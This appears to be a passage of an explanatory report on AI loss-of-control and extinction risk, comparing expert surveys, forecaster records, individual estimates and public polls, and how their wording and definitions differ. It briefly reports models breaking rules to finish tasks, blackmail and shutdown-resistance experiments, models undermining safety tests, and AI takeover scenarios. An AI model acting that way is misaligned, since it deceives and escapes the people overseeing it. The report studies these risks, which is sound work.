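Capability has the strongest evidence of the three things that an active loss of control would require. Researchers have repeatedly measured it with pass-or-fail tasks, and the break-ins of 2026 confirmed part of it on real systems.

Expert judgement has also shifted. In a briefing for a January 2026 debate, the House of Lords Library wrote that experts agreed AI systems were not then capable of undermining human control. By July, Bengio and colleagues had written in the Singapore Consensus that control-undermining capabilities and behaviours were "now a major challenge to safety testing in practice". However, a model needs far less capability to undermine a test than to escape human control permanently, and no experiment or incident has shown a model capable of permanent escape.

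Incidents also provide direct evidence of opportunity, though of a more modest kind than a catastrophe would require. Models reached real companies and government websites, sometimes because of a mistake and sometimes because their developer had given them access. None of these incidents put a model in charge of anything that many people's lives depended on.

The evidence is weakest for propensity. There is strong evidence that models sometimes break rules to finish a task, but much less that a model would work to stay out of human control when neither its task nor its prompt pushed it that way. The blackmail and shutdown experiments come closest to showing this, but in both, the results changed drastically depending on a few words of instruction or whether the model thought the situation was real.

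## How likely experts think it is, and what their numbers refer to

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI will kill everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reported the estimate correctly, but a summary above the article changed the deadline to "this decade", about six years earlier, which made the claim much stronger.

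Experts also give probabilities for quite different events. Hubinger's figure is for extinction. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Christiano warned that same week of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control", which people might survive. A panel of 272 experts convened by MIT researchers gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance each of causing a catastrophe by 2030, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. The panel's definition of catastrophe was much broader and covered any of over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. Hurricane Katrina cost more than $100 billion, so someone could accept the panel's figures and still think humanity is in no danger of dying out.

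Some of these events include others, so anyone who thinks extinction is 10% likely must give at least 10% to "extinction or permanent disempowerment". Loss of control and catastrophe can happen together, but either can also happen alone. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) points out that computer viruses have long spread almost irreversibly without bringing down the internet, and that AI could cause a catastrophe without any loss of control. Someone could therefore consistently put loss of control at 30% and catastrophe at 5%, or the other way round.

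### A narrower event with a higher number

The most quoted figures come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley that surveys people who publish at leading AI conferences. Its October 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents, 15% of those it contacted. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers to three versions of a question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". No respondent saw more than one version.

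| What would cause the disaster | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The control question has the higher median, although it covers fewer cases. Every disaster that results from inability to control advanced AI also results from AI advances, but if people cause the disaster by using an obedient AI system to make a pathogen, only the broader question about AI advances covers it. A single person who answered 5% to the broad question and 10% to the narrow one would be contradicting themselves.

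No respondent did that, because different people answered each version. But AI Impacts assigned the versions at random, so the groups should have held similar views. If the wording made no difference, a gap this large between the means would appear in fewer than 1 in 100 such surveys. The 2022 survey also had medians of 5% and 10%. The wording is therefore a more likely explanation than chance.

Perhaps naming a cause makes a disaster easier to imagine. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked some professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked others how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two countries would suspend relations. The second group gave higher probabilities.

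Some researchers may also have answered the control question as if people were certain to be unable to control advanced AI. Suppose someone thinks there is a 40% chance of this, and a 10% chance of disaster if it happens. They should answer 4%, but they would answer 10% if they read the question that way.

The medians also exaggerate the difference. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a small shift in opinion can make the median jump from 5% to 10%. The means differ by only about three points.

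Wording can change estimates by far more than this. Grace and colleagues cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how the researchers asked. Graduates who saw example odds of unlikely events gave much lower estimates.

### Newer surveys

AI Impacts repeated its survey in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the median for the general question had doubled to 10%. The mean rose only to 18.3%, so opinion probably shifted less than the median did. About 10% of the people contacted replied, and researchers at the leading companies were probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less.

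Most of these researchers worry more about other risks from AI. When asked about the next thirty years, 83% thought that AI making false information easier to spread deserved substantial or extreme concern, while 46% thought the same about a powerful AI with badly set goals.

Estimates can depend as much on who answers as on how the question is worded. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that before an event at Harvard, audience members gave a mean answer of 50.5% to nearly the same question as the 2023 survey's. People who choose to attend such an event are probably more worried than most, but the difference in the question and the gap of more than two years may also have affected the result.

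Interviews with company insiders have a similar problem. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance of extinction at about 50%. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts it at 10% or more. Palisade Research, the non-profit that interviewed them, found interviewees through its own contacts and acknowledges that the sample is not representative.

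In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 30.4% found it very plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. That figure is a share of respondents, not a probability. It also refers to AI posing a major risk, which it could do for five years without causing any harm.

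### Superforecasters and specialists

Most AI researchers have no particular skill at forecasting. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, an American non-profit, ran a tournament that brought specialists together with "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes the two groups as having different claims to knowledge about humanity's future.

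The experts and superforecasters disagreed a great deal about AI. Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute* gives the median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 as 3% among the experts and 0.38% among the superforecasters. Structured debate hardly narrowed the gap.

Their record so far does not settle who is right. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* examined 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found the specialists and superforecasters about equally accurate overall. The specialists look better on AI progress, because they had given an average probability of 24.6% to advances that then happened, compared with the superforecasters' 9.7%. But this comparison leaves out advances that didn't happen, so it favours anyone who gives high probabilities to everything.

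### Being wrong about speed

*AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while company leaders slightly overestimated it.

Some of the errors were very large. The median researcher in AI Impacts' December 2024 survey expected AI to solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, around 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd himself had predicted a score of 32% on FrontierMath, a test of extremely hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but the best score had reached 94% by September.

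Other forecasts were more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast of 40% for FrontierMath in 2025 was almost exactly right, but the median forecast for a cybersecurity test was 20 points too low. Todd notes that most forecasters were also right that AI would not yet have had large effects on GDP or employment. Hanania, in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, argues that correctly predicting rapid progress does not show that AI will transform the world.

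How much these errors should change an estimate of catastrophe depends on the deadline. Suppose a forecaster gave a 20% chance that AI capable of taking over would exist by 2030, and a 5% chance that, if it existed, it would take over by then. The overall probability is 0.20 × 0.05, or 1%. If faster progress raises the 20% to 80%, the overall probability rises to 4%. For a deadline of 2100, the forecaster might have started at 90% instead of 20%. Raising that to 100% would increase the overall probability only from 4.5% to 5%.

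Faster progress could also raise the 5% by leaving people less time to test and correct AI systems. But a maths score is poor evidence about that figure, which depends on what goals the systems pursue, what they can access and how people respond. The superforecasters' record is therefore a good reason to distrust their figures for the next few years, but a weaker reason to distrust their 0.38% for 2100, unless they got that figure by doubting that very capable AI would exist by then.

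### From a coin flip to one in ten thousand

On 9 November 2026, Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, told an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". In the text Christiano and Wiblin published, a takeover means that AI systems pursue their own goals and decide what happens on Earth, and that a person trying to stop them would be as ineffective as one trying to stop the US military. Christiano thinks many people could well die in a takeover, but one that killed nobody would still count.

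He gave no percentage for this and said any number would be a subjective opinion. However, Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that in September he had put the chance of catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three. Together these figures imply a risk of about 6% a year in the second and third years, if no such loss occurs in the first.

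Two larger numbers from November are easy to confuse with these. Christiano said a takeover would be something like a coin flip if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could, which he doesn't expect. He also gave a one in three chance that, without a slowdown, AI powerful enough to overthrow a government could exist within a year, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026). This second estimate is only about what AI could do, and an AI that could overthrow a government might never try to.

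Christiano told his listeners that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most of them, but he did not put a number on this claim. Cancer causes about a quarter of deaths in Canada, so for a typical Canadian the claim would mean a more than roughly 25% chance of dying in an AI accident.

LeCun is at the other extreme. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists his estimate of existential risk from AI as below 0.01% and associates it with the view that people won't build unfriendly AI. It also reports that users of the prediction site Metaculus put extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5%, with AI contributing about three percentage points. Christiano's 15% is more than 1,500 times LeCun's figure. The two define the risk differently, and they also disagree about whether engineers can choose a machine's goals.

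It is unclear whether such numbers mean anything. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, called a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate", but also said, "Nobody knows how to estimate it" (International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*). Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objects in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that scientific claims have to be falsifiable. If no takeover has happened by late 2029, that will not refute Christiano's 15% estimate, because he gave an 85% chance of no takeover by then. Forecasters can build a track record on smaller questions, as Todd's comparison shows, but not on human extinction.

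### What the public is asked

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (30 September 2026) found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". This figure measures how many people are concerned, not how many expect extinction or how likely they think it is. Someone who put the chance at 1% could reasonably be very concerned. In the same poll, 52% were more worried about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% were more worried about autonomous AI agents harming it.

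Questions about likelihood get much lower figures. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll from around the start of June in which 27% of registered voters said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI. Only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. Timing may explain part of the difference from Quinnipiac's 73%, because the Hugging Face break-in and the warnings from Anthropic's staff came between the two polls.

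A single poll can also produce very different headlines. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* covers a September survey by Politico. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% saw a moderate one. The 63% headline combines all three groups, but a headline could also have used only the first group (17%) or the first two (37%).

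### How to read a number

A probability of an AI catastrophe is hard to interpret without knowing who gave it, what event it covers, by what date, and what it is conditional on. For instance, Carlsmith's estimate of over 10% is for an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070. It isn't directly comparable to Christiano's 15%, which measures something different.

The condition attached to a forecast is the easiest part to overlook. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that experts see a roughly 25% chance that two more of the eight largest democracies will become authoritarian by 2040 *if* AI progress is rapid. To estimate the overall chance, someone who thought rapid progress was 40% likely would multiply the two figures to get 10%, then add the chance that progress is slower and the same thing happens.

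Some percentages are not probabilities of the event. The Forecasting Research Institute once presented 23% as the probability of a scenario with rapid AI progress. According to its *Introducing LEAP*, it corrected this after criticism, because the experts had been predicting what share of their panel would say in 2030 that this scenario best matched events. A grade of evidence such as "weakly plausible" isn't a probability either.

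Averaging the published figures doesn't help. The average of Christiano's 50% and LeCun's 0.01% is about 25%, but that is not an estimate for any event either of them was talking about.
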